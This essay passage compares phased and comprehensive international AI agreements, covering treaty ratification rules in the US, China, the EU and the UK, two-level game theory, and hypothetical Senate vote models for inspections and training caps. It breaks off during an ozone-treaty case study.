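# Phased versus comprehensive international agreements on AI and their domestic ratification

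## Ratification and the kinds of first step

International agreements on artificial intelligence can range from a telephone line between two ministries to a treaty that limits what companies may build. Governments that want binding limits have two broad options, both of which require domestic approval. A comprehensive agreement is a single treaty that settles the main obligations on a subject together and goes to one ratification decision in each country. In a phased agreement, governments conclude a smaller arrangement first and leave the stronger obligations to a later one.

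A government that worries about a rival's most capable AI systems, and about its own, could set up an incident channel now. This is a standing line on which officials of the two countries tell each other about an AI system that has slipped out of control or attacked a network, of the sort Washington announced after the US-China summit of September 2026. In the United States, setting one up needs no vote. The government could instead hold out for a treaty that bars developers in either country from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The treaty would do far more, but it would take much longer and might need 67 votes if it went to the US Senate in the ordinary way. The government could also set up the channel first and then pursue the treaty, hoping that the channel makes the treaty easier to pass, though it might instead make the treaty look unnecessary.

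### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty normally passes through three stages. Governments first sign the text, which shows that they support it but usually does not bind them. Each country then obtains whatever approval its own law requires and ratifies the treaty by formally declaring its consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text, typically a set number of ratifications, and then binds the states that have ratified it.

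Years can pass between these stages. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and international lawyers generally consider it the first binding treaty on the subject. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU has ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was still not in force two years after it opened, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three member states still have to ratify, plus one more party of any kind.

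Signature has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. Portfolio also reports an argument by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it when they sign, and they change domestic rules later, if at all. Two years is not long for a multilateral treaty, so the slow start doesn't prove that the signatories have lost interest. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many countries have accepted an obligation.

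### The American routes

Internationally, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but in US practice the word covers only agreements that go to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. All other international agreements that bind the country are called "executive agreements."

The treaty route starts when the president sends the text to the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. The Foreign Relations Committee can report the treaty favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die at the end of a Congress; it stays with the committee or returns to it, and can wait there for years. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators may amend the text before voting on a "resolution of ratification," which needs two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators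 vote, it needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty.

Senate amendments and reservations need only a simple majority. A coalition of 51 senators can therefore attach conditions to a treaty that needs 67 votes to pass, and some of those conditions may reduce support in the final vote or force the president to renegotiate with the other side.

Congress can also authorize an agreement through ordinary legislation, making it a congressional-executive agreement. This requires a simple majority in each chamber, though Senate rules usually let 41 senators hold up a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), Congress mostly gives this authority in advance, by passing a statute that lets the executive conclude agreements within certain limits without a further vote. A training cap would more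 likely need approval after negotiation, since no existing statute obviously authorizes one.

The president can conclude some agreements on his own constitutional authority. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives recent examples, including a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement with Estonia on protecting classified information. The Supreme Court has upheld presidents' use of this power to settle claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about the power's limits, which remain unclear.

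The remaining route is a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not legally binding. Presidents claim the power to make these without Congress, though Congress has sometimes disputed how far that power goes. Political commitments are not ratified, but they can still matter to a later vote because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, non-binding texts sometimes lay out the expected terms of a future binding agreement.

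Most US international agreements are now executive agreements rather than Senate treaties. A draft restatement of US foreign relations law, excerpted on the American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, gives the historical counts. The country concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. A study cited in the draft found that 88.3 percent of the agreements made from 1946 to 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 percent on the president's authority alone. So the growth of executive agreements came mostly from Congress delegating power, and much less from presidents acting against its will.

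Which subjects must go to the Senate is an open question. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the preference of Congress, and courts have tended to dismiss challenges without deciding them. The choice is largely political, and it determines which legislators' votes decide whether the agreement gets its majority.

A president may also rely on a treaty that the Senate has already approved as authority for a later agreement. The Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over US troops partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, and had known that this one was planned. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Court would necessarily have ruled the same way if the Senate had not known. By this logic, senators could approve a first AI treaty that plainly authorizes later agreements, and those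 agreements might not need another two-thirds vote. Justice Department lawyers went further, concluding in an opinion reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site that Congress can authorize the president to substantially change US obligations under an existing treaty, including an arms control treaty.

Congress has narrowed the choice of how to approve arms agreements. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act forbids any action under that act or another statute that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, unless the Senate consents to it as a treaty or both houses pass further legislation. Before 1994, the rule covered any such limit, whether or not it was militarily significant.

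It is unclear whether this rule would cover a cap on AI training. A model that runs military drones or finds targets might be an armament, but a commercial chatbot is not obviously one. A president could also point out that the prohibition covers action under a statute, and claim to be acting under the Constitution alone. Opponents of the deal would contest that, and could reasonably argue that a limit on the most powerful general systems also limits the armed forces.

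Congress has less control over instruments it never votes on. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 at first covered only binding agreements that did not go to the Senate as treaties. Since Congress amended it in 2022, the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list, with texts, of all international agreements that the government signed or otherwise concluded the previous month. The amendment also added "qualifying non-binding instruments." A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee requests it in writing. The State Department must also state the legal authority for each item and publish that information within 120 days after the item takes effect.

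A written AI incident channel with China would probably qualify. But the act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and such a channel could well be set up under one of these. The Congressional Research Service also reads the act, with some doubt, as requiring officials to write down oral agreements only when they are binding.

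The State Department often reports international agreements late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), which audits the executive for Congress, found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late at one or both of the two required reporting points. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions one agreement that Congress learned of nearly five months after the fact. Nixon would prefer a return to Senate treaties, but readers need not share that preference to accept her main point, that telling legislators about a deal is not the same as asking for their consent. A government that starts with an unratified step avoids a vote, but it also gets no evidence of how the legislature would vote on anything stronger.

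### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the kinds of agreement that need the committee's decision, including treaties on peace, territory and extradition, and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, reviews these first and can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee does not in practice defy the Communist Party leadership, so the important bargaining happens earlier, among the leadership, the ministries and the military. Ratification is still not automatic. China signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996 but has not ratified it.

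The EU concludes international agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, where the member governments sit, authorizes negotiations and signature; the European Parliament votes yes or no on most important agreements; and the Council then concludes the agreement for the Union. The European Parliament's resolution of March 11, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), gave consent to the AI convention and passed by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026), about twenty months after signing. It already had an AI Act and declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that law, an advantage that a training cap would lack. A security treaty might follow a different path. Parliament's consent is not necessary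 for agreements that deal only with foreign and security policy, while agreements that also involve the powers of member states usually need ratification by every member state.

In the United Kingdom the government ratifies treaties, and Parliament can only object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither house votes against it. The House of Lords can make ministers explain why they want to ratify anyway, but cannot stop them. The House of Commons can block ratification repeatedly, though this is unlikely when the government has a working majority. In exceptional cases ministers may skip the procedure. The harder vote is often on the legislation that implements the treaty, because a treaty does not change British law by itself. A cap on AI training, for example, would need an Act of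 Parliament to bind companies in Britain.

The same treaty is therefore much more likely to be ratified in some countries than in others. Of the four procedures, only the American treaty route lets just over a third of one chamber block ratification.

### Kinds of first step

Five arrangements come up repeatedly as candidates for the first step.

| First step | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
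| Exploratory arrangement | A dialogue, communication channel or joint study that creates no limits on what states may do | An AI incident channel |
| Political commitment | A promise between governments that is not legally binding | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |
| Framework convention | A binding treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later treaties, called protocols | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
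| Partial treaty | A binding treaty that covers only part of the problem | The 1963 test ban, which left underground nuclear tests legal |
| Interim agreement | A temporary arrangement meant to hold until a fuller one replaces it | The five-year US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers of 1972 |

People confuse exploratory arrangements with political commitments because both usually do not need ratification. An exploratory arrangement such as an incident channel requires a government only to talk, whereas a political commitment might require it to halt a training run, and its opponents at home can object to that even if no court could enforce the commitment.

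The binding forms should be judged by what happens if the next negotiation fails. A partial treaty remains useful, as the atmospheric test ban would have been even if no later treaty had followed. An interim agreement expires, and a framework convention without protocols leaves little besides institutions. This limitation of framework conventions matters for AI because several proposals use that model.

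An agreement's title doesn't reliably show what kind of first step it is. The Council of Europe calls its AI treaty a framework convention, but it leaves much of the detail to national law rather than to protocols. For example, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures." The kind of arrangement also doesn't determine how it is approved. The 1963 test ban went to the Senate as a treaty, whereas both houses of Congress approved the 1972 missile freeze by joint resolution.

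### Three meanings of "phasing"

When officials say that they favor a phased approach, they may have any of three things in mind.

A phased approach may involve several agreements, each with its own ratification. For example, governments may ratify a framework convention and, years later, ask their legislatures to ratify a protocol with real limits. The legislature has two chances to refuse, and by the second, the duties are heavier and its members may have changed.

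A phased approach may mean an executive step followed by a treaty. A president opens an incident channel or makes a political commitment without a vote, and a binding treaty goes to the Senate later. This requires only one vote, but it comes late, and senators have had no part in the first step.

A phased agreement may also mean a single treaty whose obligations take effect in steps after one ratification. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear forces in three phases over seven years, and the U.S. Senate voted on the whole schedule at once. An AI treaty could work the same way, with reporting in the first year, inspections in the second and a cap on training in the third.

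For ratification, a staged treaty is like a comprehensive agreement. Legislators approve every step at once, including the final cap, so the cap needs no second vote. They can still obstruct it later, for instance by withholding money, and a president may withdraw. But a separate protocol, or a treaty that follows an executive step, can fail simply because a third of the Senate declines to support it. The drawback of a staged treaty is that its supporters have to win the vote for the hardest obligation at the start.

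### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played on two boards at once. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. A leader has to play on both boards, and a move that makes sense on one may be ruinous on the other.

Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out. Senators, ministries, trade unions or generals might make that decision. He cites Japan in 1930, where the military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. By this definition China also has a Level II, even if few of its votes take place in public.

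The central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all possible agreements that would win the approval needed at home. Both sides have to approve the same text, so a deal is possible only where their win-sets overlap. Larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Requiring a two-thirds vote almost always leaves a smaller win-set than requiring a simple majority.

A small win-set can nevertheless help a negotiator. Suppose two countries are bargaining over how many data center inspections a treaty should allow each year. (The numbers are invented to illustrate Putnam's reasoning.) Country A's legislature will accept any treaty with at least 20, and Country B's will accept up to 60, so anything from 20 to 60 can pass in both. Now B adopts a stricter voting rule, and its legislature will accept no more than 35. The range shrinks to between 20 and 35, which is closer to what B wanted, and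 B's negotiator can truthfully say that he would like to offer more but could not get it ratified. If B's ceiling drops to 15, however, no treaty can pass in both countries.

American negotiators know the tactic well. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam credits the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who also saw that it could lead to deadlock.

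When a government signs an agreement but fails to ratify it, its partners stop trusting its promises. Putnam distinguishes a government that breaks its word because it gains from cheating from one that cannot deliver because ratification failed, which he calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. A country considering a training cap with the United States has to ask first whether the Senate would approve the agreement, and then whether the United States would comply with it.

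Disagreement at home can enlarge the win-set. Putnam imagines constituents choosing between two versions of an agreement, A and B. Suppose 45 percent would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, another 45 percent would accept B but prefer no agreement to A, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each version would then beat no agreement with 55 percent support, so the negotiator could agree to either one. If 90 percent wanted A and rejected B, only A could be ratified. But the example assumes a simple majority. Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, 55 percent would not be enough to ratify either version.

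The part of the theory that matters most for phasing is the comparison with no agreement. Legislators voting on a treaty choose between the text in front of them and whatever happens without it, and the less they mind the outcome of rejection, the smaller the win-set. Rejecting a comprehensive treaty usually leaves things as they were before the talks, while rejecting the second half of a phased agreement leaves the first half in place for as long as it lasts.

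## How a first agreement changes the votes for the next one

How legislators vote on a second agreement may depend on what the first one gave them, what they learned from it, and whether it changed the interests of the companies and voters they represent. Economists and political scientists have modeled all of these effects, mostly for tariffs or economic reforms. Their models show what has to be true for a small first agreement to make a larger treaty easier or harder to ratify, though they can't predict a Senate vote on AI.

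The examples below mostly use a simplified Senate in which all 100 senators vote and a treaty needs 67 votes. Fifty senators favor every part of a proposed AI treaty and 30 oppose every part. The other 20 are the pivotal bloc, whose votes decide whether the treaty passes. Supporters need at least 17 of them. A proposal gets a positive number if the bloc prefers it to having nothing, and a negative number if the bloc would rather have nothing. All the Senate numbers are hypothetical.

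### When the first agreement gives the pivotal senators what they wanted

Suppose the treaty has two parts. Part X lets the United States and China inspect each other's largest data centers. Part Y caps AI training. The pivotal senators want to know what China is building, so they value X at +3. They expect Y to hurt companies in their states, so they value it at -2.

| Vote | Value of a yes vote to the pivotal bloc | Votes in favor | Result |
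|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y together | 3 - 2 = +1 | 70 | Passes |
| X alone, as a first step | +3 | 70 | Passes |
| Y alone, after X is in force | -2 | 50 | Fails |
| Y alone, as a first step | -2 | 50 | Fails |

The bloc accepts the cap only in exchange for inspections. Once inspections are in force, the bloc keeps them however it votes on the cap, so it has no reason left to accept the cap. The supporters lose the bloc's votes because they secured inspections first and left the cap for later, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

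*A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy, 1997) found the same effect in trade policy. In Levy's model, voters differ in how much they gain or lose from trade, and the voter in the middle, the median voter, decides the outcome. Freer trade gives people more products to choose from, but it also changes wages and the return on capital, which hurts some people. A bilateral deal with a similar economy can give the median voter much of the extra choice with little disruption to income. That voter may then reject a multilateral agreement that would have won a majority without the bilateral deal. Deals between countries with similar amounts of capital and labor are the most likely to have this effect.

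Levy concluded that bilateral deals can never increase support for multilateral free trade. Suppose the median voter would reject the multilateral agreement today. If a bilateral deal passes, that voter must be better off with it, and so has even more to lose by moving to the multilateral agreement. If the median voter would accept the multilateral agreement today, it would already pass, so a bilateral deal can only hurt its chances. Liu's comment on the paper, also titled *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, identified a problem with the production function in Levy's model and reworked the model with a different one. The voting argument doesn't depend on how companies make their products, but the conditions under which a bilateral deal reduces support for the multilateral agreement might.

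This result depends on having a single decisive voter. In the Senate, different groups can object to different parts of a treaty. Suppose 57 senators like both inspections and the cap. Another 33 dislike foreign inspectors (-3) but like the cap (+2), and the last 10 like inspections (+1) but strongly dislike the cap (-4). The full treaty is worth -1 to the 33 and -3 to the 10, so it gets only 57 votes. If the Senate votes on the two parts separately, inspections pass with 67 votes and the cap then passes with 90. The phased route succeeds where the comprehensive one fails, even though no senator's preferences change.

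But this only works if the 10 senators don't expect the cap to follow. If they do, they will treat a vote for inspections as a vote for the whole treaty and oppose it, leaving inspections 10 votes short. A president who announces that the first agreement is a first step towards a training cap may lose these senators.

*Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey of the theory, covers some models in which regional trade blocs are "stumbling blocks" to wider agreements and others in which they are "building blocks" in the long run. Levy's result is therefore best read as a warning about cases where the first deal gives the decisive voters most of what they want from trade.

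### When legislators don't know how a treaty will turn out

The analysis so far assumes that senators know exactly what each part of the treaty is worth to them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that voters who don't know how a reform will affect them can reject it, even if most of them would support it after trying it.

Their simplest example has 100 workers, 40 in an industry that the reform will help and 60 in an industry that it will hurt. After the reform, 20 of the 60 move into the growing industry. These 20 and the original 40 each gain 0.2, while the 40 workers left behind each lose 0.2. The economy gains overall, and if all the workers knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

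The 60 workers in the declining industry know that 20 of them will gain, but not which 20. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an average loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote against the reform and it fails. They are rational, they aren't averse to risk, and they know that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform they later regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 90 workers out of 100 face an average gain of 0.015, so everyone votes yes, but 70 of them turn out to lose and can repeal the reform at the next vote. Voters can therefore reverse a reform that hurts most of them, but if they reject one that would have helped, they never find out, because it never takes effect. In the two-period version of the model, with periods of equal length, a reform that fails in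 the first vote also fails in the second. Fernandez and Rodrik call this a bias towards the status quo.

A training cap would create the same kind of uncertainty. A company near the cap might lose its lead, or it might benefit because the cap holds back a richer rival. Senators also don't know whether inspectors could verify a training run without learning trade secrets. But unlike the voters in the model, they could learn from countries that tried a similar arrangement while the United States stayed out.

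#### The value of a trial

A first agreement can let legislators learn whether verification works, which they can't learn from a treaty they reject. Suppose the 20 pivotal senators value the full AI treaty at +4 if verification works and -4 if it doesn't, and think the chance that it works is 0.4. The treaty's expected value to them is 0.4 × 4 - 0.6 × 4 = -0.8, so they vote against it, and it gets only 50 votes.

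Now suppose the two governments propose a one-year trial in which inspectors check a few training runs. The trial lowers the bloc's payoff by 0.5 and shows everybody whether verification works. If it works, the bloc ratifies the treaty and gains 4. If it doesn't, the bloc rejects the treaty and loses only the 0.5. The trial's expected value is 0.4 × 4 - 0.5 = 1.1, so the bloc accepts it. If the trial reveals nothing, the bloc rejects the treaty anyway and the trial is worth -0.5.

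Real trials fall somewhere in between. Suppose a trial gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether or not verification works, and the bloc follows the result. The trial's value is then 4*q* - 2.9, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.725. A trial that is right 70 percent of the time is better than guessing, but its value in this example is -0.1. The bloc also has to believe the results. A president could probably arrange some trials without a vote, but senators will learn little from a success if they never see the data or suspect that officials chose the easiest sites.

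A trial can also make ratification less likely. Suppose the bloc puts the chance that verification works at 0.6. The treaty is then worth 0.8 to the bloc and would pass immediately with 70 votes. But a trial is worth 0.6 × 4 - 0.5 = 1.9, so the bloc would rather run the trial first. The treaty then has only a 60 percent chance of passing. A trial may be better for the country, because it avoids a treaty that can't be verified. But supporters whose only aim is ratification should offer trials only to senators who would otherwise vote no.

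#### The option to go back

A trial is attractive partly because governments can stop after it. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modeled large economic reforms, drawing on Eastern Europe's transition from communism. In their model, people are unsure how the reforms will turn out overall and how they themselves will fare, and the government chooses the pace and order of the reforms. They found that gradual reforms can be easier to start than a "big bang," in which the government makes all the reforms at once.

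In the Senate example, the choice depends on how much the bloc loses if the United States withdraws. Suppose the United States ratifies the full treaty immediately, finds out whether verification works before much harm is done, and can then withdraw. If the bloc loses 3 from withdrawal, the treaty is worth 0.4 × 4 - 0.6 × 3 = -0.2, and the bloc rejects it. If the bloc loses only 1, the treaty is worth 1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0, which is almost as good as the trial. So the trial's advantage comes mostly from being easy to abandon. A comprehensive treaty with an easy exit can do nearly as well, and it needs only one vote.

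An easy exit, however, makes people less willing to adapt to a rule, because the rule may disappear. Fernandez and Rodrik found that voters sometimes reject a temporary reform that they would accept if it were permanent. Changing jobs costs a worker the same either way, but the higher wage ends when a temporary reform does. A cloud company would likewise hesitate to rebuild its data centers for inspectors if the treaty might lapse in two years.

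Dewatripont and Roland were more hopeful about gradual reform. When a big-bang reform would leave investors waiting to see what happens, gradual reform may give them less reason to wait. In the working-paper version, also called *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, they add that the extra investment can make reforms harder to reverse. Their finding is compatible with Fernandez and Rodrik's, because the expectation that a reform will end is what discourages investment, and a gradual reform need not be temporary.

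### Finding out whether the other side will cheat

Senators may trust the inspection equipment and still doubt the other government's intentions. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models two partners who choose together how much is at stake in their relationship, then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray each other. Some partners would keep a long-term bargain and others wouldn't, and neither side knows which kind it is facing.

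The solution is to start with low stakes and raise them over time. In a summary of the research project behind this work, Watson explains that a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may be induced to cheat early, while the stakes are still low. His example is arms reduction, where a country that carried out a huge agreement while the other side cheated would face disaster. In his later *Starting Small and Commitment*, he finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because they can always start with lower stakes. Governments have less freedom to start small, because even a tiny treaty takes months of officials' time.

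A small first agreement reveals a cheater only if the cheater doesn't wait for a larger one. Suppose a government gains 1 by cheating on a small agreement and 10 by cheating on the full treaty, and that it gets no further agreements if it cheats on the small one. If it values a gain in the next stage half as much as the same gain now, waiting is worth 5 to it and cheating now is worth 1, so it will comply with the small agreement and cheat on the full treaty. At that discount, a cheater prefers to wait whenever the gain from cheating more than doubles from one stage to the next.

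Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested a similar idea in the laboratory with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Pairs played it twice, and the best plan was to raise the stakes in the second round, but not by too much. Players who could divide the stakes themselves chose this plan and gained more from it than players given the same stakes by the experimenters. This supports the idea that starting small can build cooperation when both sides choose it, although two people in a laboratory don't need a legislature's approval and can see at once whether the other has cheated.

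For AI, the gap between what the first step and the final treaty require is a serious problem. Answering calls on an incident channel takes little effort, and a government that planned to evade a training cap would have every reason to answer promptly. Senators could therefore learn little from good conduct on the channel about whether that government would obey the cap. They would learn more from a trial inspection of a real training run, because the other government would have to give something up to comply. The inspectors would also need a reasonable chance of catching a violation, since undetected cheating looks the same as compliance.

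In Watson's models, the rules also affect how quickly untrustworthy partners are revealed. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best arrangements reveal them quickly. His 1999 paper selects a different outcome, one that holds up when the partners can renegotiate the schedule, and that outcome doesn't reveal them quickly. Governments can nearly always renegotiate, so supporters of a phased AI agreement probably shouldn't count on a single early test to show whether their partners can be trusted.

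### When the first agreement changes people's interests

An early agreement makes a later treaty less likely to pass when it gives the pivotal bloc what it wanted, and more likely when it resolves the bloc's doubts. It can also help by changing the bloc's interests. In the data-center example, the bloc valued the cap at -2 because of companies in its states. If operating under inspections leads those companies to want the cap too, the bloc's value may rise above zero, and the cap would then pass with 70 votes instead of failing with 50.

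*Resistance to Reform* describes four cases in which business opposed opening the economy to trade but became the policy's strongest defender once it was in place. Authoritarian governments carried out these reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Fernandez and Rodrik attribute the reversal to uncertainty, since business owners learned which of them would gain only after the reforms. But all of these governments could impose the reforms without seeking approval, so the cases don't show how a democracy would get the first step approved.

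A comment in the same journal, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives another explanation. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved then vote to keep it. They may do so even if they would have voted against the reform at the start with full knowledge of its effects. If the same holds for treaties, a first agreement could win support for a second by changing people's situation, without convincing anyone that opponents of the first were wrong.

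Dewatripont and Roland argue that governments should order reforms so that early ones create constituencies for later ones. For an AI agreement, that would mean starting with something that makes companies or agencies invest. A requirement to install monitoring hardware might do this. Chipmakers would sell the hardware, inspectors would build careers on it, and companies that had paid to comply might want rivals to face the same limits. An annual dialogue between officials would give few people outside the participating ministries a stake in further agreements.

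The interest groups that a first agreement creates may also oppose the next one. Companies that have adapted to a weak rule may defend it against a stronger one, particularly if it keeps out smaller competitors. A company that sells monitoring hardware wants more monitoring, but it may not want a cap that would leave fewer chips to monitor. Supporters of phasing therefore have to show that the people who gain from the first agreement would also gain from the second.

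### Starting with a few committed states

Governments can also phase an agreement by membership. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why states might use "sequential construction," admitting members one after another, in an order based on their preferences, rather than starting with everyone.

A small example shows why the order can matter. Suppose five states are deciding how many inspections a year a treaty should require. Their preferred numbers are 50, 45, 40, 25 and 15, and each would accept up to twice its preferred number rather than have no treaty. If all five must agree at the start, the treaty can require at most 30 inspections, because the state that prefers 15 will accept no more.

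Suppose instead that the three most committed states begin alone and decide by majority vote. They settle on 45 inspections. The state that prefers 25 would accept up to 50, so it joins. Two of the four members would like to reduce the number to 40, but two isn't a majority, so it stays at 45. The least willing state remains outside. If it later becomes willing to accept 45 but would still prefer far fewer, its entry gives the members who want fewer inspections a majority, and they can reduce the number to 40. That is still more than the 30 that all five would have agreed to at the start. The founders could protect the original number by requiring a larger majority to change it.

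The drawback is that one state is missing from the agreement for years. How much this matters depends on what the agreement covers. Four countries that inspect each other's factories get some benefit without a fifth, but four that cap AI training may get very little if the fifth is home to the leading developers, or if developers can move there. Even a very good treaty among committed states might limit hardly any of the most powerful models if the United States and China did not join.

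Starting small in this way also changes the vote in a country that joins late. Because the treaty already exists, its legislators decide only whether their country will join. If members share safety information or sell chips only to each other, staying out puts the country at a disadvantage, which gives the pivotal bloc a reason to vote yes. But if the country can benefit from other countries' restraint without joining, the bloc may prefer to stay out. Founders can make a yes vote more likely by reserving some benefits for members, provided that holdouts can't easily get them elsewhere.

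### Promises, deadlines and changes of mind

One objection to the simple voting examples is that legislators bargain across time. In the data-center example, the pivotal senators could promise to vote for the cap next year if the supporters agree to inspections now. The pivotal senators would get +1 overall instead of nothing, and the supporters would get their treaty. Legislators often make such deals, and those who break them find it harder to make new ones.

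But once the inspections are in force, keeping the promise leaves the bloc worse off by 2. Fernandez and Rodrik point out a similar problem with compensation, where a majority that has promised to pay the losers from a reform may have reason to break its word once the reform has passed. Senators can fairly safely rely on promises from colleagues they will work with next month, but not on promises about a vote in eight years, since every Senate seat comes up for election within six years and a new senator isn't bound by a predecessor's deals.

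Governments can try to write the promise into the agreement, for example by having inspections expire after three years unless both countries have ratified the cap. When the bloc votes on the cap, it then chooses between keeping both parts (+1) and losing both (0), so it votes yes. But the supporters like inspections too, so as the deadline approaches they will be tempted to extend them without the cap, and a bloc that expects this will wait rather than vote for the cap. Temporary arrangements can last a long time, as the provisional trade agreement of 1947 did.

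The threat is more believable if the first part can't survive without the rest. Dewatripont and Roland (1996) include such complementarities between reforms in their later work on gradual and big-bang strategies. If China would stop admitting inspectors unless the United States accepted a cap, the bloc couldn't keep inspections by voting against the cap, even if American supporters wanted to keep them. The worked example assumed that inspections would be worth +3 with or without a cap, which is much of the reason the phased route does badly there.

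Supporters may also foresee this danger. Suppose they value inspections alone at +1 and the full treaty at +5, and believe that accepting inspections alone would end any chance of a cap. They should then hold out for the full treaty if they think it has more than a 20 percent chance of passing. In the data-center example it would pass with 70 votes, so they should hold out. Fernandez and Rodrik mention a related case, in which voters reject a reform at first so that they can adopt it later for a longer period, but rule it out because periods of unequal length seem artificial. Such periods are natural for treaties, since an interim deal may last five years and a final one several decades. The phased route therefore does the most harm when supporters misjudge the pivotal bloc, or when they accept the small agreement because the full treaty isn't yet on offer.

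Finally, senators' preferences change between votes for reasons unrelated to the first agreement. A serious AI accident could suddenly turn the bloc's -2 for a cap into +2, and a Chinese breakthrough could turn some of the 50 supporters into opponents. Elections also change the vote count. If a stronger treaty passes ten years after a weak one, its support may have come from the weak treaty, a disaster or a new Senate majority. To determine which, a historian has to find out which legislators or interest groups changed position after the first agreement, and why.

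## Whether a first agreement builds support, tested on ozone and missile treaties

In theory, a first agreement can help the next one pass by settling legislators' doubts or by giving companies a stake in stronger rules. Either way, those legislators or companies must then persuade enough of the pivotal bloc to support the next agreement.

A first agreement can fail to help a later treaty pass in several ways. It may produce no useful evidence, or evidence that doesn't address opponents' objections. The companies that gain from it may have no influence over the senators whose votes matter. Or the later treaty might have passed without it.

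That last possibility is a problem for the examples that supporters of phasing like best. The table lists five Senate votes on treaties that followed an earlier agreement or prepared the way for a later one. The last column shows how many senators could have switched from yes to no without defeating the treaty.

| Treaty | Year of Senate vote | Vote | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1988 | 83-0 | 27 |
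| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 1988 | 93-5 | 27 |
| START I (long-range nuclear forces) | 1992 | 93-6 | 27 |
| START II (deeper cuts) | 1996 | 87-4 | 26 |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | 2022 | 69-27 | 5 |

Only the Kigali vote was close. No bloc was pivotal in the other votes, so their totals can't show whether an earlier agreement had won over a bloc whose support was needed. An earlier agreement could still have helped by removing opposition in the years before those votes.

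### From Vienna to Montreal

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information but put no limits on CFCs. Governments had failed to agree on limits, so they adopted the convention by itself and arranged to keep negotiating.

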